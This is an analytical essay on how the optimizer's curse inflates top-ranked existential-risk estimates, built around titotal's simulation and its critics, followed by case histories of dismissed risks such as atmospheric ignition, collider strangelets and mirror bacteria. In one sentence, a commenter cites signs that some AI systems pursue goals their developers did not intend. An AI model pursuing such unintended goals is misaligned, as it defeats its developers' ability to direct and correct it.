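Jim Buhler questioned whether very different causes share a prior, in a July 2026 comment on titotal (2026), *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, which simulates the ranking of existential risks. Buhler knows roughly how effective health programmes tend to be, so a spectacular estimate for a new one is probably too high. But Buhler sees no reason to expect a project against existential risk to be about as effective as an average health programme. Without what Buhler calls a "cross-cause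 prior", the optimizer's curse gives no reason to lower the estimate for that project.

Buhler raised this doubt about projects, but it also applies to threats, since AI and asteroids may not belong in one population. Suppose the assessor gives the speculative threat its own prior, centred on 1 in 1,000 (*m* = −3, *t* = 1). Its adjusted value is then −2.8, a median of about 0.16%, which is 50 times the grounded threat's median. However, the assessor would need a reason for choosing 1 in 1,000 other than the argument that produced the 1% estimate, because reusing that argument would count it twice.

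One reply to these objections is that people who rank threats by their raw estimates also rely on a prior. The formula leaves the estimates almost unchanged only when *t* is much larger than *s*. If *s* is 2, keeping 90% of an estimate's distance from *m* requires *t* = 6, so about a third of threats would have to lie more than six orders of magnitude above or below the middle of the prior. Chris Smith wrote that it is often "very hard to defend any particular prior", and that includes a prior this wide. This argument works against anyone who takes the raw estimates at face value, but it is weaker against Smith, who would rather compare opportunities under several models than rely on a single set of probabilities.

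Another way to avoid specifying a prior is to use two independent, unbiased estimates for each threat. The assessor picks the top threat using one set and takes its probability from the other. Chance errors in the first set then don't affect the probability taken from the second, so the selection adds no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this for choices in general. For existential risks, the two sets are likely to share some errors, so the second estimate could also be too high. The method also doesn't correct the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others.

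Both Gelman's group and Smith and Winkler also proposed hierarchical models, which use the estimates to help determine the prior. If the logarithms of many estimates have a variance of 5 and the error variance is 4, the logarithms of the true values must have a variance of about 1. This calculation requires knowing the error variance, which is difficult to estimate because disagreement between forecasters reflects only the errors they do not share.

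A hierarchical model's prior also has to be estimated from the whole candidate pool. The probabilities of the nine named threats in Ord's table have an average logarithm of −3.8, or about 1 in 7,000. With *t* = 1 and a prior centred there, the speculative threat in the example would have a higher expected probability than the grounded one. But the table leaves out threats that Ord considered and found negligible, and including them would lower the average. If the average fell below −4.8, the grounded threat would rank first. An assessor who estimates the prior from a published list can therefore get the order wrong because of threats the list omits, even if the listed estimates don't change.

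## Simulation: ranking a hundred threats with large errors

The optimizer's curse inflates the top estimate by an amount that depends on the spread of the true probabilities and the size of the errors. Nobody has measured either for existential risks. In June 2026 the blogger titotal assumed values for both and simulated an assessor ranking a hundred threats. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was about 60,000 times its true probability.

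### How the model works

The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a true probability *p* for a threat. The formula is *p* = 10^−7/*u*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Draw an error *e* from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The assessor's estimate is *p* × 10^*e*, and any estimate above 100% counts as 100%.
3. Do this for 100 threats and pick the one with the highest estimate.
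4. Repeat the whole process several thousand times and take the median overestimate.

For example, if *u* is 0.2 and *e* is 3, the true probability is 5 in 10 million and the estimate is 5 in 10,000, a thousand times too high. About 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, a spread that titotal chose based on how widely forecasters disagree in surveys.

The formula in the first step produces a power law with an exponent of 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million. Under this law, a threat ten times as probable is ten times as rare:

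| True probability above | Average number of threats among 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 |

In one run that titotal describes, the top-ranked threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%, so the estimate was more than 300,000 times too high. Several of the threats that were actually the most dangerous ranked in the bottom half.

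The number 100 is a guess at how many threats an assessor considers. Ord published about ten estimates, but titotal assumes that he loosely considered many more threats. titotal's count includes threats that an assessor dropped after a rough calculation, though whether they should be included is a separate question.

The power law is the part of the model that titotal trusts least. He chose it because many measures of danger roughly follow one over some range, including deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, the energy of asteroid impacts and the intensity of solar flares. Their exponents mostly lie between 2 and 3. But each of these patterns describes events of one kind, such as earthquakes of different sizes, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. Many of the patterns also fail for the largest events. He cites a study of 15 natural phenomena in which only two fit a simple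 power law and one fit a double power law.

The floor has almost no effect on the size of the overestimate, because moving it shifts true and estimated probabilities together. titotal set it at 1 in 10 million so that the top estimates would be a few percent. He says the ten highest estimates from his example run would not look out of place on an effective altruist forum. This resemblance is weak evidence for the model, since he chose the floor to produce numbers of that size.

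### How the number of threats matters

In this model the true probabilities lie close together, so the threat that ranks first is usually one with an unusually large upward error. The size of the largest error depends on how many errors there are. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the average largest value among *n* draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that is accurate for any *n* from 2 to 100 million:

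average largest value ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4

One standard deviation is two orders of magnitude here, so the largest error in orders of magnitude is twice the result:

| Threats | Average largest error, in standard deviations | In orders of magnitude | As a factor | Median overestimate in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1,200 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 100,000 | 60,000 to 100,000 |
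| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 3 million | about 1 million |

The simulated figures are a little lower than the largest errors, partly because the threat with the largest error doesn't always rank first. A threat with a slightly smaller error and a higher true probability can beat it. (For 100 threats, titotal gives 60,000 in one place and about 100,000 in another.)

titotal describes the overestimate as roughly proportional to the number of threats, but neither his own figures nor the formula support this. Going from 10 threats to 100 multiplies the largest error by about 90, going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 30, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 by about 17. The growth slows because very large errors are so rare on a bell curve that each further step up takes many more draws.

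An assessor therefore doesn't need to know the size of the pool precisely. If there are 200 threats instead of 100, the largest error is three times as large. The size of a typical error matters much more. With 100 threats, cutting the standard deviation from two orders of magnitude to one would reduce the largest error from a factor of about 100,000 to a factor of about 300.

### Changing the other settings

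titotal also varied the exponent, the size of the errors and the assessor's general bias.

The exponent controls how far apart the true probabilities are. Raising it from 2 to 4 brought them closer together but hardly changed the overestimate, because errors already dominated the ranking. Lowering it to 1.5 spread them out and noticeably reduced the overestimate, but didn't eliminate it.

The standard deviation of the errors had a larger effect. titotal's rule of thumb is that the overestimate grows a hundredfold for each order of magnitude added to the standard deviation. Calculating the largest error among 100 threats suggests about three hundredfold. Reducing the standard deviation from three orders of magnitude to two barely improves the choice of threat, but reducing it from two to one puts a considerably more dangerous threat at the top of the ranking. He puts this gain at roughly tenfold,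 while his separate comparison of grounded and speculative threats implies about fourfold.

A general bias multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it changes the size of the overestimate but not the ranking. Without bias, the top estimate is about 60,000 times too high. If the assessor underestimates every threat by a factor of 1,000, it is still about 60 times too high. If the assessor overestimates every threat by the same factor, it should be about 60 million times too high. titotal gives 100 billion for this case, which is too large for a thousandfold bias to produce.

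Combining several favourable settings can make the curse disappear. With only 10 threats, errors of one order of magnitude, widely spread true probabilities and a strong bias against predicting doom, the top estimate can be too low. With the opposite extremes, the top estimate was a trillion times too high. That doesn't describe anyone's ranking, because a 1% estimate would then imply a true probability of 1 in 100 trillion, far below the original floor.

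### Grounded and speculative threats

In another run, half of the 100 threats were grounded, with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two orders. titotal drew the true probabilities for both groups from the same power law, so neither group was more dangerous. But a speculative threat nearly always ranked first. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

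(The model's formulas give ratios of about 110 and 3 for 50 threats of each kind, and about 175 and 4 for 100 of each, so the published figures may come from a run with twice as many threats. The direction is the same.)

titotal compares this with Ord's table, where the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Since 100 is less than 175, he argues that Ord could keep his estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk, if he thought the AI estimate was much more uncertain. The argument assumes that the two risks came from the same population of threats and that their errors are as large as the model's.

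It also compares medians, although expected probabilities matter more to a donor. The table applies Bayes' rule to the model's own power law and errors, for two top threats whose estimates are about 175 times apart:

| | Speculative | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.3% | 0.019% |
| Median true probability | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 650,000 |
| Expected true probability | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 62,000 |

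The grounded threat has four times the median probability of the speculative one, but the speculative threat has a slightly higher expected probability. A speculative threat with a 3.3% estimate is almost certainly negligible, but there is a small chance that the estimate is about right, and that chance accounts for most of the expected probability. This result depends on the upper tail of the power law. If no threat could have a true probability above 1%, the grounded threat would have the higher expected probability, at about 1 in 65,000 compared with 1 in 100,000 for the speculative one.

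A top estimate of 3.3% is about 85,000 times the median true probability of the top-ranked threat, but only about 1,700 times its expected probability. Ranking is also more useful when measured by expected probability than by the median. The top-ranked threat has twice the median probability of a threat picked at random, but about 12 times the expected probability.

### How much the threats really differ

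The true probabilities in the default model have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for the errors. The variances are 0.19 and 4, so less than 5% of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between threats. The errors mostly determine the ranking because of how titotal set up the model.

dan.pandori, a commenter on titotal's post, made this objection. In the simulation, nearly all the true probabilities lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude. dan.pandori thought the range of true probabilities was much too narrow and the errors were probably too large, and concluded that the choice of settings "fully explains your results". Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, replied that assessing more threats would widen the range of true probabilities but also create more chances for a huge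 error. dan.pandori agreed, but said the problem was the assumed spread, not the number of threats.

titotal answered with a rerun in which he lowered both the exponent and the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5. In one example, the most dangerous threat was really seven orders of magnitude more probable than the least dangerous, but the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high. Over many runs, the median overestimate was more than 100. He also pointed out that the model leaves out threats below the floor, which is one reason the range looks narrow.

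The curse persists when the simulation is rerun with a change in the direction dan.pandori suggested, but the headline figure falls by a factor of up to several hundred. The errors are still larger than the real differences between threats, since an exponent of 1.5 gives the true probabilities a standard deviation of only about 0.87 orders of magnitude.

A simpler model shows what happens when the real differences are larger still. Suppose the true probabilities also follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with standard deviation *t*, and the errors have standard deviation *s*. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *t*²), so the highest of 100 lies on average 2.51 times that far above the middle. The share of this distance that comes from error is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²). Multiplying the two gives

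average overestimate, in orders of magnitude = 2.51 × *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²)

| | True spread *t* = 0.43 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of two orders of magnitude (*s* = 2) | 80,000 times | 31,000 times | 3,500 times |
| Errors of one order of magnitude (*s* = 1) | 200 times | 60 times | 13 times |

In the table, a bell curve with a larger spread produces a smaller overestimate than titotal's power law, which places most threats close together. This qualifies his argument that the power law is a cautious choice. He reasons that power laws leave unusually large gaps between the most extreme values, which makes it harder for errors to change the order of the top threats.

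Every combination in the table still gives an overestimate of at least 13, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. We can't tell from published estimates which column is right. Ord's estimates, for example, range over eight orders of magnitude, but that range reflects both real differences and his errors.

titotal readily admits that the size is uncertain. He says that the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than his figure, and that if his argument is wrong, the power law is the most likely reason. dan.pandori also conceded that the case for smaller errors was "very weak" and rested mostly on finding the model's results silly.

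### Errors that threats share

The model draws each threat's error separately. Errors shared between threats would weaken the curse. In earlier simulations, titotal found that correlated true values strengthen it, but he expects that the two effects together would reduce the overestimate here.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate when every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get results for this case from the results for independent errors. If ρ is zero or higher, each error can be split into two parts:

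error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × separate part

The shared part moves every estimate equally and averages zero, so it doesn't affect which threat ranks first. The average largest error therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ) on the logarithmic scale. For 100 threats with errors of two orders of magnitude:

| Correlation between errors | Average largest error, in orders of magnitude | As a factor |
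|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 4.3 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3,500 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 40 |

If the errors are moderately correlated, the overestimate is still large. Nobody knows the actual correlation, and it probably differs between pairs of threats. Errors about AI and engineered pandemics may be more strongly correlated than errors about AI and asteroids.

Averaging many people's estimates, as dan.pandori suggested, would also reduce the noise, but only the part that the assessors don't share. If 25 assessors made independent errors with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, averaging the logarithms of their estimates would cut the standard deviation to 0.4 orders of magnitude. The largest of 100 errors would then be a factor of about 10.

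titotal doubts that discussion removes much error in practice. Even if debate corrected a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the result would still be 500 times too high. He also points to how few minds changed in the 2022 tournament. And people who think a threat is serious may be more likely to join the groups that study it, while sceptics leave.

### Whether anyone can check the model

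According to titotal, the model's main weakness is that it is hard to validate. As a partial test, he suggests having a research group rank dangers in a comparable field where the true probabilities are known. This would show how large the group's errors are in that field, but not whether its errors about unprecedented threats are similar.

He answers critics of his rough assumptions by saying that existential risk estimates are also largely guesses, so anyone who rejects the model for relying on guesses should be equally sceptical of the estimates. That is a fair reason to distrust both, but it doesn't support any particular correction, because someone who rejects the model's numbers can't use them to justify dividing an estimate by 60,000.

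Another objection is that it seems wrong to lower an estimate so far without learning anything new about the threat. titotal answers that coming first in a very noisy ranking is new information, just as winning an auction suggests the winner has bid too much. Assessors could also have corrected their estimates already. GiveWell, for instance, divides its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about 8 because the estimate relies heavily on a single randomised trial. titotal looked for similar corrections in work on existential risk and found none, though he acknowledges that some people may lower their numbers out of modesty.

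Many people have estimated only the risk from AI, so they have no ranking for the curse to distort. titotal accepts that the curse would not affect an estimate for a threat chosen at random. But people are asked about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because others ranked AI highly. If those others overestimated the risk because of a mistaken belief, someone who shares that belief will make the same error without comparing any threats.

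### Whether AI's high rank is a shared mistake

When titotal reruns the model, a different threat usually comes first. Real assessors keep putting AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics near the top. If their errors were independent and as large as the model's, this agreement would be very unlikely.

He attributes this to the groups' influence on each other. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI safety, rated a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat and expected it by 2015. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky came to see AI as the greatest danger, and he later wrote a chapter about it for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Effective altruists mixed closely with the community around Yudkowsky, and Ord worked alongside Bostrom before publishing *The Precipice*. titotal thinks it plausible that these early writers overestimated the risk from AI and passed the error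 on. He suggests that if history had gone differently, the founders might have worried about alien invasions instead. He admits that such a story is harder to tell about nuclear war.

Jack_S, another commenter, called this an extraordinary claim that needs far more evidence. Jack_S argued that many people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it or gave it a number. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, recognized it from a different intellectual background, as did researchers in China. Jack_S also objected that the model contains almost no threats with a high probability and has no step in which assessors learn from evidence. The first objection is correct, since the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000.

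The 2022 tournament gives Jack_S some support, since its superforecasters, few of whom had ties to effective altruism, also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. The test is imperfect because participants could read earlier arguments about AI. Their median was also far below Ord's figure, so independent thinkers can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on a probability.

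Jack_S's other argument is that the evidence has grown. The comment cites research on whether AI could help people engineer pandemics, the cyber capabilities of current systems, and signs that some systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the model's terms, such evidence would make the error in the AI estimate smaller, which would change the correction enormously. Under titotal's own power law, an estimate of 10% implies these true probabilities:

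| Standard deviation of the error, in orders of magnitude | Median true probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 |

Cutting the error from two orders of magnitude to one raises the corrected probability more than a thousandfold. Jack_S doesn't say how far the evidence has narrowed the error. Tests of what AI systems can do are more direct evidence about whether they could cause a disaster than about whether such a disaster would kill everyone, the step forecasters have the least data to judge.

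## Case histories: threats dismissed by calculation or expert opinion

The top estimate in a noisy ranking is probably too high. An estimate low enough to get a threat dropped from the list holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that a journal published in 2010, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

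P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is right. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The case where the argument is right then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

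With the same two allowances, other calculated risks come out like this:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 million times |
| Zero | 1 in a million | – |

Once the calculated risk is well below one in a million, its exact size hardly matters. In Ord's table, asteroids are a thousand times as dangerous as stellar explosions, but these allowances would shrink the gap to a factor of two.

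### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions as one source of evidence on P(not A). In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound.

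Ord and colleagues also looked at hospitals, where staff have strong reason to get simple sums right but got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases. People who assess catastrophic risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord's team doubted that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggested 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for one simple calculation.

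*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides newer evidence for this. It describes an automated check of published AI papers, which found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. Human experts reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83% of them. But perhaps few of these mistakes affect a paper's main conclusion, so the average is better evidence of how common mistakes are than of how often arguments fail.

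Arithmetic is only one place where an argument can go wrong. Ord and colleagues separate the theory, the model built from it and the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

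### How dangerous a flaw would be

P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. One objection is that it may be tiny, since a mistake in a safety report does not make the Earth more fragile. If it is also one in a billion, the total risk stays at one in a billion, and allowing for a flaw does not change the estimate.

Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what P(X|not A) should be, but say that anyone who sets it very low needs a substantive argument. For natural risks, humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries provides one. By the rule of three, it puts the natural risk of extinction below about 0.15% a century, even if every calculation about exploding stars is wrong. For new technologies, P(X|not A) is a prior, roughly what someone would have believed about the threat without the argument that dismisses it.

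A flaw in an estimate of one in a billion probably means the risk is higher than reported, because almost any alternative figure is higher. A flaw in a moderate estimate could just as well mean the risk is lower.

A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail only once in a million cases, and the risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory give much less protection.

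Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. They supposed, very pessimistically, that there was a 90% chance they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in 10 million.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on the theory of atomic bombs when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if a bomb made the air hot enough, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the matter to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked out that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he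 recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

At that point the dismissal rested largely on one expert's calculation, and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists therefore could not call ignition impossible, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had wanted further experiments.

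Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Bethe said the answer was clear before the first bomb test in July 1945, but the full report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dates from 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value. The losses were larger at every temperature. At the most extreme temperatures they were larger only by a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis.

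The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not ignite.

The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence than the bomb tests that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because they could have revealed a danger without killing everyone. Ignition would have left no survivors, so anyone looking back at the tests would find that none had caused it, however high the risk was.

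In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this, since the 1946 report gives no probability. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, one-ninth of the figure Buck reported.

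In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the worry that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire, along with the earlier estimate of its probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe answered that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities, and that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reached the same conclusion using very cautious assumptions. That is still the accepted view in 2026.

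### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, was built to smash gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched until the whole Earth became strange matter.

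Kent lists five conditions for the collider to cause a catastrophe: stable strange matter exists, some of it has a negative charge, the collider can make it, it survives being slowed down, and it then grows without limit. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but Kent thought the last two would be plausible if the first three were true.

Brookhaven asked the physicists Busza, Jaffe and Wilczek of MIT and Sandweiss of Yale to review the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that they considered a catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and also ruled out by observation. A separate group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also judged the collider safe, but CERN was planning similar collisions of its own. Kent thought that such reviews should include experts with no stake in the experiment.

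Both groups relied partly on cosmic rays, which have been causing collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or converting stars at any noticeable rate. From this they calculated upper limits on the risk. The CERN group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Kent pointed out that this allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. The CERN group also said that the limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But a limit of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to 100% over that time, so it does not rule out near-certain destruction.

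The Brookhaven panel's limits ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions. The panel at first described even 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, the panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions, tightened the limits tenfold and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to get its authorisation renewed on the revised case. (All of these figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower.)

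*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains why physicists' usual habits are a poor guide to judging catastrophic risks. In everyday research, they can ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, and hardly anyone takes seriously a scenario that requires two or three such ideas to be right. But when the planet is at risk, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high.

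Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

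Critics twice found faults in the safety case for RHIC, but neither fault made a disaster look likely. This somewhat supports the objection that the risk can be tiny even when a safety argument is flawed, at least where other arguments still hold.

For CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began high-energy runs in 2010, the main worry was microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

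- Several physical theories predict that such black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they didn't decay, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged ones that got stuck in the Earth long ago.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

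The dense stars also help with the selection problem, because people would be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 when speaking at Oxford. No argument is reliable enough to support such a number. If the chance that the argument was flawed were one in a trillion, and the risk if it was flawed were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10^−24, which is 10^16 times higher.

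Ord and colleagues praised the layered case but didn't think it should settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had argued for a figure that low, but CERN went ahead.

Dunlop and Fischer (2026) report in *The many lives of RHIC* that RHIC delivered its last colliding beams in February 2026, after a quarter of a century. The LHC stopped for an upgrade in June and is due back in 2030. By the time it stopped, it had produced 54 million billion proton collisions in each of its two largest experiments, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. As with the bomb tests, survival is weak evidence that the risk was small. Physicists' searches for microscopic black holes at the LHC, which found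 none, are more informative.

*Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) cites a safety study of a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. In models of space with more than six dimensions, a stable black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the solar system to become dangerous.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and warned that self-replicating machines might escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. This scenario became known as grey goo. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine.

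Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, made the most detailed calculation that same year. Replicators give off heat as they work, so fast ones would be easy to detect. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which might leave time to respond. Freitas therefore recommended monitoring. He had shown that there were limits on how fast and how secretly the catastrophe could unfold, but not that it was impossible.

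The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that self-replicating nanomachines were impossible because the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Eric Drexler, who had proposed such machines, replied that his designs did not need these fingers, and the two argued in print without reaching agreement. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future.

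Drexler largely dropped the worry that year, in a paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that factories could make molecular products without free-roaming replicators, so a runaway accident was unlikely, and someone would have to build dangerous replicators on purpose. They considered other uses of the technology, such as weapons, a more pressing danger. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey seem to have agreed, since they gave nanotechnology weapons ten times the extinction risk of nanotechnology accidents.

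Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and researchers have given the scenario little attention since. The case for dismissing the risk of an accident is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of engineers' design choices and has not had experimental checks like those that followed the 1946 report on ignition.

### Severe solar storms

In 1859 the largest solar storm on record disrupted telegraph systems around the world. A weaker storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A repeat of the 1859 storm could damage electricity grids across several continents, but it would not kill people directly, because the atmosphere shields the ground from most of the radiation. Many assessors therefore treat solar storms as a threat to infrastructure, and Ord's table has no row for them.

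Estimates of the chance of another solar storm like that of 1859 within a decade vary widely. In 2012 the space physicist Pete Riley put it at about 12% by extrapolating from smaller storms. David Roodman re-examined the evidence in 2015 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and estimated well under 1%. He thought some popular accounts had exaggerated the danger, but still wanted more research. A 2019 statistical study by Moriña and colleagues gave a range of about 0.5% to 2%.

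All three estimates cover only the chance of the storm itself. To estimate the existential risk, an assessor would also need the chance that grids fail over a wide area for months and the chance that civilisation then never recovers, and nobody has good data for either.

The astronomical evidence on solar storms has become slightly less reassuring. Tree rings preserve traces of a burst of particles in 774 that was far stronger than anything instruments have recorded. In 2024, astronomers who had examined more than 50,000 Sun-like stars reported that such stars produce enormous flares about once a century on average, although the Sun may behave differently. In May of that year, the strongest solar storm in two decades caused only minor trouble for power grids.

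Humanity's long survival is less reassuring about solar storms than about exploding stars. It shows that solar storms don't kill humans who live without electricity, but not what a storm like that of 774 would do to eight billion people who depend on it. As of 2026, governments remain seriously concerned about solar storms. Most assessors still don't rank them as an existential risk, a judgment based much more on opinion than on calculation.

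### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Scientists had discussed the idea for decades, mostly as a curiosity or a distant research goal. Some had raised the dangers, but many assumed that such an organism would struggle to live on the nutrients found in nature and so would be harmless outside a laboratory.

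In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that this assumption was probably wrong, and published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so the defences of humans, animals and plants might all fail against mirror bacteria. Natural predators, such as viruses that attack bacteria, might fail too. The scientists also concluded that mirror bacteria could probably find enough food to spread. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and evolution, as well as synthetic biologists, some of whom had been working toward mirror life and gave it up.

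The scientists said nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away. Researchers and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits. Much of the disagreement has been about those limits, because individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce.

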